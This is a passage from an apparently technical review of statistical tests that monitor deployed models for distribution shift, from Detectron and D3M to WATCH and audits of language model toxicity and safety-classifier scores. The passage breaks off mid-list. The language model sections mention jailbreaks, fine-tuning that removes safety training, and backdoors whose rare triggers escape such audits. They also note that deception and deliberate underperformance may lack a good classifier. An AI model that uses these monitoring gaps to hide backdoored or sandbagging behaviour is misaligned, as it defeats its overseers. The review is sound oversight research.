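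Ginsberg and colleagues note that the Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the class of models is too simple to contain the true rule, as in the toy example with straight-line classifiers. The test covers only classification so far, and it takes more computing time than simple comparisons of outputs. When the researchers trained a model on pictures of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on pictures of people with darker skin. If a hospital responded to such an alarm by withdrawing the model, patients with darker skin could get worse care, so they argue that the test does not excuse failing to collect more diverse data.

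### D3M: sampling rivals instead of training them

The Detectron has to train new models for every batch, and it needs the original training data each time. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping that data, and a small device may not have room for it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M, which avoids both problems by building the possibility of disagreement into the deployed model.

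1. Train the network with a last layer that outputs a bell curve of possible scores for each class instead of one score. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. For a batch of inputs, draw 5,000 sets of labels from these bell curves. Record the largest share of inputs on which any one set differs from the model's own answers.
3. Before release, repeat this on 1,000 batches drawn from held-out source data, and set the threshold at the level that 90% or 95% of them stay below.
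4. After release, compute the same number for each new batch and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

Since only the last layer varies, the samples mostly agree with one another. To get more variety, the researchers flatten the sampled probabilities where needed and then draw each label at random from them instead of taking the most probable class.

This makes D3M quick, but it also changes what the test measures. D3M draws the labels separately for each input, so a set of labels isn't the output of any single rival model. The largest disagreement depends only on how unsure the model is about each input. For example, if each of ten labels has a 10% chance of differing from the model's answer, the most extreme of 5,000 sets will usually differ on five or six. If the chance is 20%, it will usually differ on seven or eight. D3M is therefore closer to a monitor of the model's uncertainty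 than to the Detectron, and like other such monitors, it should miss cases where the model is confidently wrong on the new inputs.

The paper's theorems concern an ideal version of D3M that can search all rival models about as accurate as $f$ on the source. They assume two classes and a shift in the inputs alone, with the labeling rule unchanged. Two further conditions matter:

- The limit on false alarms applies if no such rival disagrees with $f$ more often on the target than on the source. That is a stricter requirement than $f$ staying accurate, so the theorem doesn't protect against false alarms on every benign shift.
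- High power requires that the most any rival can disagree with $f$ on the target exceeds the most any rival can disagree with it on the source, and that the batch is large enough.

The second condition can fail even when disagreement has risen. Suppose one rival disagrees with $f$ on 2% of source inputs and 8% of target inputs, and another on 10% and 5%. The first rival is a warning sign, but the ideal test does not raise an alarm because it compares the highest disagreement on target inputs, 8%, with the highest on source inputs, 10%. In such cases its power is at most roughly its false alarm rate. An accurate model reduces this risk, because two models that are each wrong on at most 3% of source inputs can disagree on at most 6% of them.

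The bound on false alarms also includes a term that shrinks as the training set grows, at a rate that depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings a class of models can fit. With a safety margin of 0.05 on the rivals' error rate, the term becomes small only with more than about 400 training examples per unit of VC dimension. That is feasible for a simple linear model, but for a large neural network the bound probably gives no guarantee.

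### D3M on hospital data

The most useful experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year up to the end of 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than competing methods. The Detectron lacks this kind of evidence, though the experiment covers only one benign shift in one group of hospitals.

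They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and every method, including D3M, raised many alarms. Deaths were nearly ten times as common among the older patients (7.8% against 0.8%), so the shift was easy to notice.

D3M's results on the three benchmarks above varied a lot between training runs. The table shows the average and standard deviation of its power over ten runs.

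| New inputs | Camelyon17 | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |

A hospital trains its model once, so its test's power could fall anywhere in this range, and the hospital would not know where. With 200 inputs, the power was at least 0.99 on all three benchmarks and hardly varied between runs.

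Even these figures are favorable to D3M. D3M was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, while the figures printed beside its own for other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. The comparison also leaves out the entropy version of the Detectron, which reached 0.88 on heart disease with 20 inputs. The researchers tuned D3M's settings on shifted data, which an operator would not have. They also discarded any run whose false alarm rate on source data was above 10%, which an operator could do too, since it needs only source data.

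### Running the tests every week

The Detectron and D3M both give a verdict on one batch. Neither is sequential, so the 5% applies to a user who runs the test once. If a hospital tests a new batch every week and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%,$$

assuming that the weekly tests are independent. The hospital should expect two or three false alarms a year, and is more likely than not to see the first within 14 weeks.

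In reality, the weekly tests share a threshold. With 100 calibration runs, the true weekly false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8% instead of 5%, and the hospital would not know which. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year would then be 80% or 99%.

The simplest repair is to divide a yearly error budget among the weekly tests. To keep the probability of a false alarm at 5% over a year, each test gets a level of 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. But 100 calibration runs are too few for that level. Even if the alarm goes off only when a batch's result is more extreme than all 100 of them, this will happen by chance about once in 101 weeks, which gives roughly a 40% chance of a false alarm over a year. The hospital needs about 1,040 runs, and the Detectron trains up to five models in each run. D3M's 1,000 calibration batches take much less computation, but they all come from the same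 held-out data, so they contain less information than 1,000 separate batches would.

The stricter level also reduces the test's power. The table gives estimates of the loss for a hospital that tests ten inputs a week, based on the Detectron's results and assuming that its test statistic follows a bell curve with the same spread whether or not the data has shifted.

| Shift | Weekly power at 5% | Weekly power at 0.05/52 | Average wait at 0.05/52 |
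|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.5 weeks |
| Heart disease | 0.45 | 0.06 | 18 weeks |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 27 weeks |

A large shift is still easy to find, but with ten inputs the test becomes almost useless for subtler ones. Under the same assumption, a test that had a power of 0.8 at the 5% level would need about 2.5 times as many inputs per week to keep that power.

Much of that loss comes from judging each week in isolation. Three mildly suspicious weeks in a row should count for something, and e-values make this possible. Let $p$ be the weekly p-value, computed as the share of runs (the 100 calibration runs plus the new one) whose disagreement is at least as high as the new batch's. If nothing has changed, the score

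$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$$

has an expected value of at most 1, because the average of $1/(2\sqrt p)$ over all $p$ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. The hospital can multiply the weekly scores as a bettor multiplies winnings, and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, with no need to fix the number of weeks in advance.

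With 100 calibration runs, the highest possible score is about 5, so even the clearest shift takes two weeks to detect. Under the same rough assumption as before, an alarm would take about five weeks for the heart disease shift and six for CIFAR-10.1, instead of 18 and 27. The advantage is smaller if the shift comes after a long period without one. After half a year, the product will typically have fallen to about 1/200, which adds about eight weeks to detection on the heart disease data. Restarting the test at intervals limits this delay, as it does for tests with labels.

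The guarantee requires fresh calibration runs on fresh source data each week. If the hospital instead reuses the same 100 runs every week and they happen to show unusually little disagreement, the score is too high every week and the errors multiply. For D3M, fresh runs take seconds of computing and a large stock of source data, but for the Detectron they require training up to 500 extra models a week.

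One can also calibrate on whole streams instead of single batches. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) simulates streams without a shift, records the test statistic's maximum in each, and sets the threshold near the top of these maximums. This accounts for every look during a stream of that length and any dependence between them. The paper used only 50 streams, so two or three of them largely determined the threshold, and the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the classifiers it monitored. Calibrating a weekly Detectron this way would require 52 ensembles for each simulated year.

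All of these repairs control false alarms only while the data stay the same. Suppose again that a benign shift raises the disagreement rate from 30% to 40%, and that the hospital tests 50 inputs a week. An e-value test would raise an alarm after about five weeks, much as it would for the heart disease shift, because pooling evidence over time makes any lasting difference easier to detect. Avoiding this alarm would require a null hypothesis that allows for some rise in disagreement, and a reason to believe that a rise of that size does no harm.

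## Tests that adjust to mild shifts before raising an alarm

A monitor can also avoid alarms about harmless shifts by correcting for them before testing. It reweights its old data until the inputs resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if the new data still look unusual. WATCH, which Drew Prinster and colleagues presented in 2025, works this way. It needs labels, and it builds on an older test that responds to almost any change.

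### Conformal p-values and martingales

Suppose a sepsis model gives each patient a probability of sepsis. When the hospital learns the outcome, it computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Here are the scores of nine past patients and a new one:

- six younger patients: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15
- three older patients: 0.20, 0.35, 0.50
- the new patient, who is older: 0.30

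The conformal p-value is the share of the ten scores that are higher than the new one, plus a random fraction of the new score's own 1/10 share. Two scores are higher, so the p-value is $(2+u)/10$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The data are exchangeable if every order of the ten patients is equally likely, as it is when the data are independent draws from a single distribution. If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent, so a bettor can bet on each one in turn. For example, multiplying wealth by $1.5-p$ is a fair bet, because $p$ averages 0.5. The bettor's wealth is called a conformal test martingale (a martingale is the wealth in a fair game). Ville's inequality limits false alarms as usual. If every new patient had a p-value of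 0.25, wealth would reach 20 after 14 patients.

This test does not measure harm. A bettor can just as well multiply wealth by $0.5+p$, which increases it when scores are unusually low, so the alarm can also go off because the model has improved. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed these martingales as a signal for retraining. In its experiments, they reached about $10^{70}$ after a change in the data and grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most. Fast growth can therefore accompany harm, but no level of wealth corresponds to a tolerated amount of harm.

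The ordinary version also gets slower to detect a shift as it runs, because each new score joins the pool that later scores are ranked against. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how this weakens the evidence. Suppose the pool holds 100 old scores and every score after a shift is higher than all of them. The first p-value after the shift is below 0.01, but after 100 new patients the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and after 900 between 0 and 0.9. According to *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), the detection delay of the standard method can grow like the square root of the average run length, while the delay of a better construction grows only like the logarithm.

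### How WATCH reweights the past

WATCH has four steps:

1. Run an ordinary conformal test martingale on the scores, and a second one on the inputs alone, which scores each input by its distance from its nearest neighbor.
2. When the input martingale passes a threshold, freeze the pool of past scores. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and use its probabilities to estimate $\hat w(x)$, the factor by which inputs like $x$ have become more common.
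3. Keep updating this estimate, and give each past score the weight $\hat w(x_i)$ when computing p-values.
4. Raise an alarm if a bettor on the weighted p-values becomes rich enough.

If no two scores are equal, the weighted p-value of a new patient with input $x$ and score $v$ is

$$p=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i>v}\hat w(x_i)+u\,\hat w(x)}{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)+\hat w(x)}.$$

Suppose older patients rise from a third of admissions to five sixths. Each older patient then has a weight of 2.5 and each younger patient 0.25. The two higher scores in the example both belong to older patients, so the p-value is $(5+2.5u)/11.5$, which lies between 0.43 and 0.65. A score of 0.30 is ordinary for an older patient, and the bettor no longer gains from it.

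The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift found |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, adjusted for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

In the sepsis example, the third row might mean that the hospital had started to admit children, who are unlike any past patients. The fourth row might mean that doctors had changed how they define sepsis.

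This diagnosis is a useful first guess, but it can be wrong. If the patients and the definition change together, both martingales raise an alarm, and WATCH attributes it to the change in patients. A label shift usually has the same effect, since it changes both the inputs and their relation to the labels. The fourth row can also result from a change in the model rather than the world. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies language models whose answers change under pressure from other models. The questions stay the same, so the correct weights all equal 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

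### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on models that output prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In data from a US survey of medical spending, they made younger and better-educated people more common after the first 500 of 3,000 observations. The ordinary intervals then contained the true value more often than before, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage near 90% and avoided the alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs.

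They then changed the relation between inputs and labels and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking, with the tolerance set to zero. The table gives the average number of observations from the change to the alarm. The versions without restarts had a false alarm rate of 1%, and those with restarts had an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH, restarted | Risk tracking, restarted |
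|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH was more than three times as fast. A user worried about delay would want restarts, though, and with them the advantage mostly disappeared on two of the three datasets. The ordinary conformal martingale was as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's speed doesn't come from reweighting.

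Some of the martingales' advantage probably comes from using more of the data. They used the size of every error, while the risk tracker recorded only whether an interval missed the true value. The risk tracker also needed a separate holdout and had to allow for uncertainty in its baseline. But its alarm means that misses have become more common, while a martingale's alarm means only that the errors have changed. Every shift in this comparison was harmful, so the martingales had no chance to raise an alarm over a harmless one.

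On corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. It missed slightly more alarms than the ordinary martingale when the corruption was mild, and slightly fewer when it was severe. On brightened photographs, it adjusted to the mildest level of brightening, reacted to a middle level without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm at the highest level.

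### The guarantee and its correction

The limit on false alarms holds under the null hypothesis that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and the new inputs follow exactly the distribution implied by the estimated weights. If the weights are wrong, this hypothesis is false, so an alarm doesn't count as false even when the shift is harmless. Prinster and colleagues show this in a simulation where a logistic regression classifier could not distinguish old inputs from new ones. WATCH raised an alarm even though the intervals' coverage rose well above its target. With a neural network as the classifier, WATCH adjusted to the shift and raised no alarm.

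Even correct weights reduce the effective sample size. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the precision of weighted conformal thresholds depends on the average squared weight in the old data. In the sepsis example this average is about 2.1, so 1,000 weighted past patients give about as much precision as roughly 470 unweighted ones.

The original theorem also wrongly stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, provided that the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and they published a counterexample with three coin flips. The first two flips are fair. If they differ, the third always matches the second. If they are equal, the third is fair.

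The weights depend only on which values occurred, so they are the same for "0 then 1" and "1 then 0". Each p-value is still uniform by itself, but the second one carries information about the order. Someone who bets on a low third p-value only when the second is below one half gains 8.3% on average each time they bet. The game is therefore no longer fair, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that the next observation may depend on which values came before (the "bag") but not on their order. This excludes, for example, a ward where today's patients resemble yesterday's more than last month's. The null hypothesis that WATCH tests already assumes independent observations, which guarantees bag sufficiency, so Prinster and colleagues say that the correction doesn't change their practical claims or experiments. But the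 theorem no longer supports the general claim that any kind of data can be monitored just by finding the right weights.

WATCH itself has a different gap. It uses the same frozen pool for every later p-value, so the p-values are not independent. Reused calibration runs cause the same problem in the Detectron. The paper proposes either drawing a fresh pool for every new observation or assuming that the pool matches the source distribution perfectly. The experiments did not use fresh pools, so their guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large pool. The error is small at first, but it grows. By a rough calculation for equal weights, chance differences between a pool of 1,000 scores and the source would let an ideal bettor reach a wealth of 20 after about 6,000 observations, even if the distribution had not changed.

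### Adjustable is not the same as harmless

Suppose the sepsis model misclassifies 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. If older patients go from a third of admissions to five sixths, its overall error rate rises from 11.7% to 21.7%. Under a tolerance of five points, this shift is harmful. But the model's error rate within each age group stays the same, so the weights fully correct for the shift and WATCH raises no alarm.

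Prinster and colleagues would call this shift benign, because they define harm by coverage. After reweighting, the model can keep its 90% coverage by answering "sepsis or no sepsis" more often. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor decide on treatment. When a new patient resembles so few past ones that the only valid answer is to include every possible outcome, WATCH lowers the p-value to speed up the alarm. It doesn't do this when answers merely become less useful.

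WATCH can also raise an alarm when the model has not become worse. Suppose the hospital adopts a more reliable test to confirm sepsis, so fewer of its labels are wrong and the model's measured error rate falls from 12% to 8%. The inputs are unchanged, so no weighting can explain the unusually low scores, and WATCH eventually raises an alarm and correctly diagnoses a concept shift.

Like a risk tracker with a badly chosen loss, WATCH misses any harm that its score doesn't measure. Suppose the score is the absolute error, and a model that used to overestimate hospital stays by two days now underestimates them by two days. The score is the same, but the hospital can now run out of beds.

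Since WATCH needs labels anyway, it seems better to use a risk tracker to raise the alarm and the two martingales to look for the cause.

### Confirming a correction

Sometimes users already have a correction and want to know whether the data support it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) develops a test for this. Suppose a hospital expects sepsis to rise from 10% of patients to 20% in winter. The correction multiplies the model's probability of sepsis by 2 and its probability of no sepsis by 0.89, then rescales them to add up to 1. A predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%.

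With each label, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the corrected probability of the actual outcome divided by the original one. For this patient, that is 1.64 if they have sepsis and 0.73 if they don't. If the original probabilities are right, the expected multiplier is

$$0.3\times1.64+0.7\times0.73\approx1.$$

High wealth is therefore evidence that the corrected model predicts better than the uncorrected one. It doesn't show that 20% is the right figure, or that the cause is a label shift. If a new infection made sepsis more likely in patients with the same records, the corrected model would probably also predict better. The test also doesn't check whether the corrected model is good enough to use.

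Choi ran simulations with Gaussian processes, models that output a bell curve for each prediction. With the permitted false alarm rate set at 5%, the test wrongly confirmed the correction in 3.25% of runs within 200 labels. When the shift was large, the test correctly confirmed the correction in 96% of runs after 50 labels, compared with 99% for a test designed for exactly 50. With only ten labels, correctly guessing the shift in advance gave better predictions than estimating it from those labels.

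As with any bet, users must fix the correction in advance, and a bad guess only reduces the test's power. But a badly calibrated model causes false confirmations. The false alarm rate rose to 36% when the true variance was twice the model's variance, and to 91% when it was four times as large.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test, which needs no labels, of whether a fixed set of weights corrects for a covariate shift. Users choose the features that matter, such as the share of older patients, and set a tolerance for each. The test confirms the weights only once confidence sequences show that every chosen feature of the reweighted data is within tolerance of the new data. This is stricter than testing whether the weights help. If five sixths of patients in the new data are older, weights that raise their share from a third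 to a half are an improvement but still far off. In its current form, the test can't replace the input martingale in WATCH, because it needs fixed weights and WATCH keeps changing its weights.

### Alarms on forecast streams

All of these martingales assume that the order of the data carries no information beyond what the null hypothesis allows. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested this assumption on five public series of weather, traffic, electricity use and transformer temperatures. Three pretrained models forecast the next 96 steps, and a filter continually corrected their forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's errors for drift.

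All 135 runs raised an alarm, although the researchers had not corrupted the data. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, at most about seven should have. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same program raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. The test assumes that scores are exchangeable, and in the 135 runs they were not. The alarms were therefore correct in a sense, but they were useless as a sign that the model had become worse.

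Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, traced some of the false alarms to overlapping labels. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one surprising value affects 96 scores in a row. In a simulation with no drift and an exactly correct scoring rule, overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59. Scoring only every 96th forecast removed the problem in that simulation.

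Real series have other kinds of dependence too. The martingale also raised an alarm in all 45 runs when applied without a filter to the original models' errors. Changing the type of detector didn't help, because detectors built for a long average run length also raised alarms on every stream.

Han and colleagues also ran WATCH on 180 saved streams, and it raised an alarm in every one, typically after 25 steps. In 141, the alarm came before WATCH started reweighting. Once reweighting began, the classifier could separate old inputs from new ones almost perfectly on three of the five series, and the weighted pool carried little more information than a single past score. Han and colleagues chose how to summarize the inputs, and a different choice might do better, but reweighting inputs doesn't address dependence between successive errors.

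These alarms did damage because each one made the filter adapt more aggressively. On the weather data, this raised the final error of one model's forecasts from 0.36 to about 3, and the errors of the other two grew so large that a safeguard stopped the runs. Giving the martingale only every 96th score cut the number of uncorrupted runs with an alarm from all 45 to 10 or 11. That is 22% to 24% of runs, still far above 5%, and after a lasting change in the data, the typical delay before the next alarm ranged from 640 to 8,437 steps, depending on the setup.

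## Tests of language model behavior so far

A language model's outputs can get worse because its users send different prompts or because its developer changes the model. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and to 10% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training). If jailbreaks rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, the share of harmful answers triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, although the model is the same. If the developer then releases a safer version that gives harmful answers to only 5% of jailbreaks, the share falls to 0.35%, which is still higher than at the start.

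Write $R(M,P)$ for the risk of model $M$ on prompts from the distribution $P$, and $M'$ and $P'$ for the new model and the new prompts. Then

$$R(M',P')-R(M,P)=\underbrace{R(M',P')-R(M,P')}_{\text{model part}}+\underbrace{R(M,P')-R(M,P)}_{\text{input part}}.$$

In the example, the model part is −0.25 percentage points and the input part is +0.40. A test that sends the same prompts to both versions measures only the model part. A monitor on live traffic measures the sum, which doesn't show which part caused a rise.

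### What may change, and what the null hypothesis is

Much of the work so far tests for changes in the model. Richter and colleagues compare a current model with an earlier version. Balachandran and Zhou, Xie and Liu test whether an update has made a model less accurate. A useful update is supposed to change some decisions, so *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures how often decisions change outside a region that the developers declared before training.

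Other tests monitor traffic instead of the model. Jun Wen Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* monitors the scores that safety classifiers give to incoming prompts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests for any change in a stream of text or images.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also studies alarms, but for a single conversation. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) studies a system that does not change. An auditor searches it for failures and can use earlier results to choose each new case.

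| Work | What may change | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Model | The behavior scores of the two versions differ by at most a set distance |
| Balachandran | Model | The update has not raised the average loss |
| Zhou, Xie and Liu | Model | The update has not lowered accuracy by more than the tolerance (one of four nulls) |
| Leong | Prompts | The classifier's scores are distributed as before |
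| Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues | Prompts or outputs | The data are distributed as before |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Prompts | The running risk has not risen by more than the tolerance |
| Schirmer and colleagues | One conversation | This conversation is safe |
| *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* | Nothing | The system has no failure modes |

Only the prediction-powered experiment has both changing prompts and a null hypothesis about harm. The harm in that experiment was wrong answers to benchmark questions rather than unsafe behavior.

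### The behavioral shift audit

Richter and colleagues describe two possible users of their audit. A company that keeps fine-tuning its model may want to know whether this has changed behavior it meant to leave alone. A regulator that has certified a model may want to check that the version on sale still behaves like the certified one. The audit only requires sending prompts and reading answers, so the regulator can run it without access to the model's weights.

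1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and to the current one.
2. Score both answers with a behavior classifier, for instance one that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Call the scores $b$ and $b'$.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by
$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{\exp(\varepsilon)},$$
where $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.
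4. Raise an alarm if wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

The network learns which scores are typical of each model. If the current model gives more toxic answers, $\phi$ becomes high for low scores and low for high scores, and the bettor wins whenever the current model's answer is the more toxic one. The network's outputs must stay between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below 1/2, so the multiplier is always positive.

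The tolerance limits a distance between the two models' score distributions, which Richter and colleagues define as the largest average difference that any allowed network could find:

$$D=\sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(b)-\phi(b')\right].$$

The null hypothesis is $D\le\varepsilon$. Because the bettor fixes $\phi$ before seeing the next prompt, the expected multiplier under the null is

$$\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)-\phi(b')]}{\exp(\varepsilon)}\ \le\ \frac{1+D}{\exp(\varepsilon)}\ \le\ \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\exp(\varepsilon)}\ \le\ 1.$$

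The last step holds because $\exp(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/2+\dots$, which is never less than $1+\varepsilon$. Expected wealth therefore stays at or below 1, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. The argument requires the prompts to be random draws from a fixed distribution.

Because of the division by $\exp(\varepsilon)$, an ideal bettor can lose wealth even when the distance exceeds the tolerance. The paper states that wealth always grows in this case, but that is guaranteed only when the tolerance is zero. Suppose the scores are 0 or 1, the baseline is never toxic, the current model is toxic on 10% of prompts, and $q=0.45$. Before the division, the best network multiplies wealth by 1.9 on the toxic prompts and by 1 on the rest. The distance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but log wealth grows by an average of only 0.1 × ln 1.9 ≈ 0.064 per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.08, the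 division subtracts 0.08 from log wealth per prompt, so the bettor loses wealth on a shift that the test should detect.

Subtracting the tolerance inside the bet would avoid this. The multiplier $1+\lambda\left(\phi(b)-\phi(b')-\varepsilon\right)$ also has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. With a small enough stake $\lambda$, wealth grows whenever the average of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ exceeds the tolerance. In the example, the test would raise the alarm after roughly 4,000 prompts.

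### Toxicity results

Richter and colleagues tested the audit on three chat models: Llama 3 (8B), Gemma 1.1 (7B) and Mistral (7B). They removed the safety training from each model by fine-tuning the model on 50,000 harmful answers, and saved ten checkpoints along the way. Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored the answers.

With zero tolerance and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the audit detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts. It detected more distant checkpoints with fewer prompts, often a few hundred. Results for Gemma and Mistral were similar.

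To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but this is weak evidence because each had only 24 runs, and one alarm in 24 is already 4.2%. In a more reassuring check, they compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself and got two false alarms in 240 runs, both for the same checkpoint.

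They then set the audit to tolerate some change. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as turning code into text, and all five versions became more toxic. One became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. The lowest tolerance, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings (such as a higher temperature, which makes answers more random). At that tolerance, the audit detected a change in all five versions in every run. Detections became rarer as the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original, and stopped when the tolerance was well above that distance.

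For one version, the audit raised an alarm in three of 24 runs (12.5%) at two tolerances above that version's estimated distance, where the false alarm rate should be at most 5%. Richter and colleagues give the probability of this as no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The alarms may also have been correct. The distance is a maximum over all allowed networks, and an imperfectly trained network tends to underestimate it. For two of the altered checkpoints, the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts. The tolerance of 0.0038 therefore depends partly on the network and the amount of data used to measure it.

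Richter and colleagues point out other limits:

- The audit isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a run of 4,000 prompts has a 4% chance of including it even once.
- The audit needs a behavior classifier. Noise in its scores only slows detection, but for deception or deliberate underperformance a good classifier may not exist. If the scores are just a weak proxy, an alarm may come from a change that has nothing to do with the behavior of interest.
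- An auditor can monitor several behaviors at once, but can't yet set a separate tolerance for each within one test.

### A distance is not a harm

In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 (8B) with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on translation from English into French and Spanish. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. They set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance produced by adding a few worked examples to Llama's prompts. Aya's average BLEU was 0.297 against Llama's 0.168, and the audit raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

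The researchers expected this result, and it is the right one for a developer who wants to know about any large change, though the model that set off the alarm was much better. In a repeat with larger models, worked examples changed Llama's output far more, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. Aya's larger version scored 0.123 against Llama's 0.079, an improvement of more than 50%, but the test raised no alarm in ten runs. Neither tolerance corresponds to a number of bad translations.

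A test of harm would use the scores directly. If $b$ and $b'$ measure how harmful the two answers are, the null hypothesis is that average harm has risen by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[b']-\mathbb{E}[b]\le\varepsilon.$$

The matching multiplier is $1+\lambda(b'-b-\varepsilon)$, where the stake $\lambda$ is between 0 and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Its expected value is at most 1 under the null, and the bettor loses money on average if the model is safer.

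Suppose the baseline gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, and an update either fixes three answers in every 100 or makes three in every 100 harmful. With a tolerance of 0.01 and an ideal network with $q=0.45$, the distance audit raises an alarm after about 320 prompts in both cases. The one-sided test detects the harmful update after about 280 prompts and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm about the helpful one. So ignoring improvements doesn't have to slow the test down.

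Richter and colleagues defend using distances by noting that two score distributions can have the same mean and spread while only one of them reaches dangerous values. But detecting this difference doesn't require a two-sided test, because the auditor can give dangerous scores a separate loss, as with grave mistakes, and run the one-sided test on that loss.

Zhou, Xie and Liu run four one-sided betting tests at the same time to classify a model update as improved, worsened or negligible. The null hypotheses are that the change in accuracy is at most $\delta$, at least $-\delta$, at least $\delta$ and at most $-\delta$. A verdict of "negligible" requires rejecting the last two. With a tolerance of five points, the change from ChatGPT to GPT-4 on two sets of trivia questions counts as improved, and the change from GPT-4 to Bing Chat counts as negligible. None of the methods they compared reached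 a wrong verdict in any of 19,200 runs on such updates.

A test that tolerates small harms can still let a large one build up over a series of updates. If the tolerance is one point of accuracy and ten updates each lower accuracy by 0.9 points, each one correctly passes, but the model ends up nine points worse. Balachandran divides the permitted error rate among successive updates, which limits wrong verdicts but doesn't stop tolerated losses from adding up. Comparing every new version with the original prevents this, and a regulator would use the audit of Richter and colleagues in that way.

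Balachandran's experiments also show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Storing a classifier's weights with fewer bits had almost no effect on accuracy, while halving the rank of its weight matrix typically lowered accuracy by 14 points. Both changes make a classifier less expensive to run, and an engineer might expect both to be safe.

### Shifts in the scores of safety classifiers

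Developers often place a safety classifier in front of a language model to score each prompt for harmfulness. Leong monitored Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions passes a threshold.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set. There were five such sets:

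- paraphrased harmful prompts
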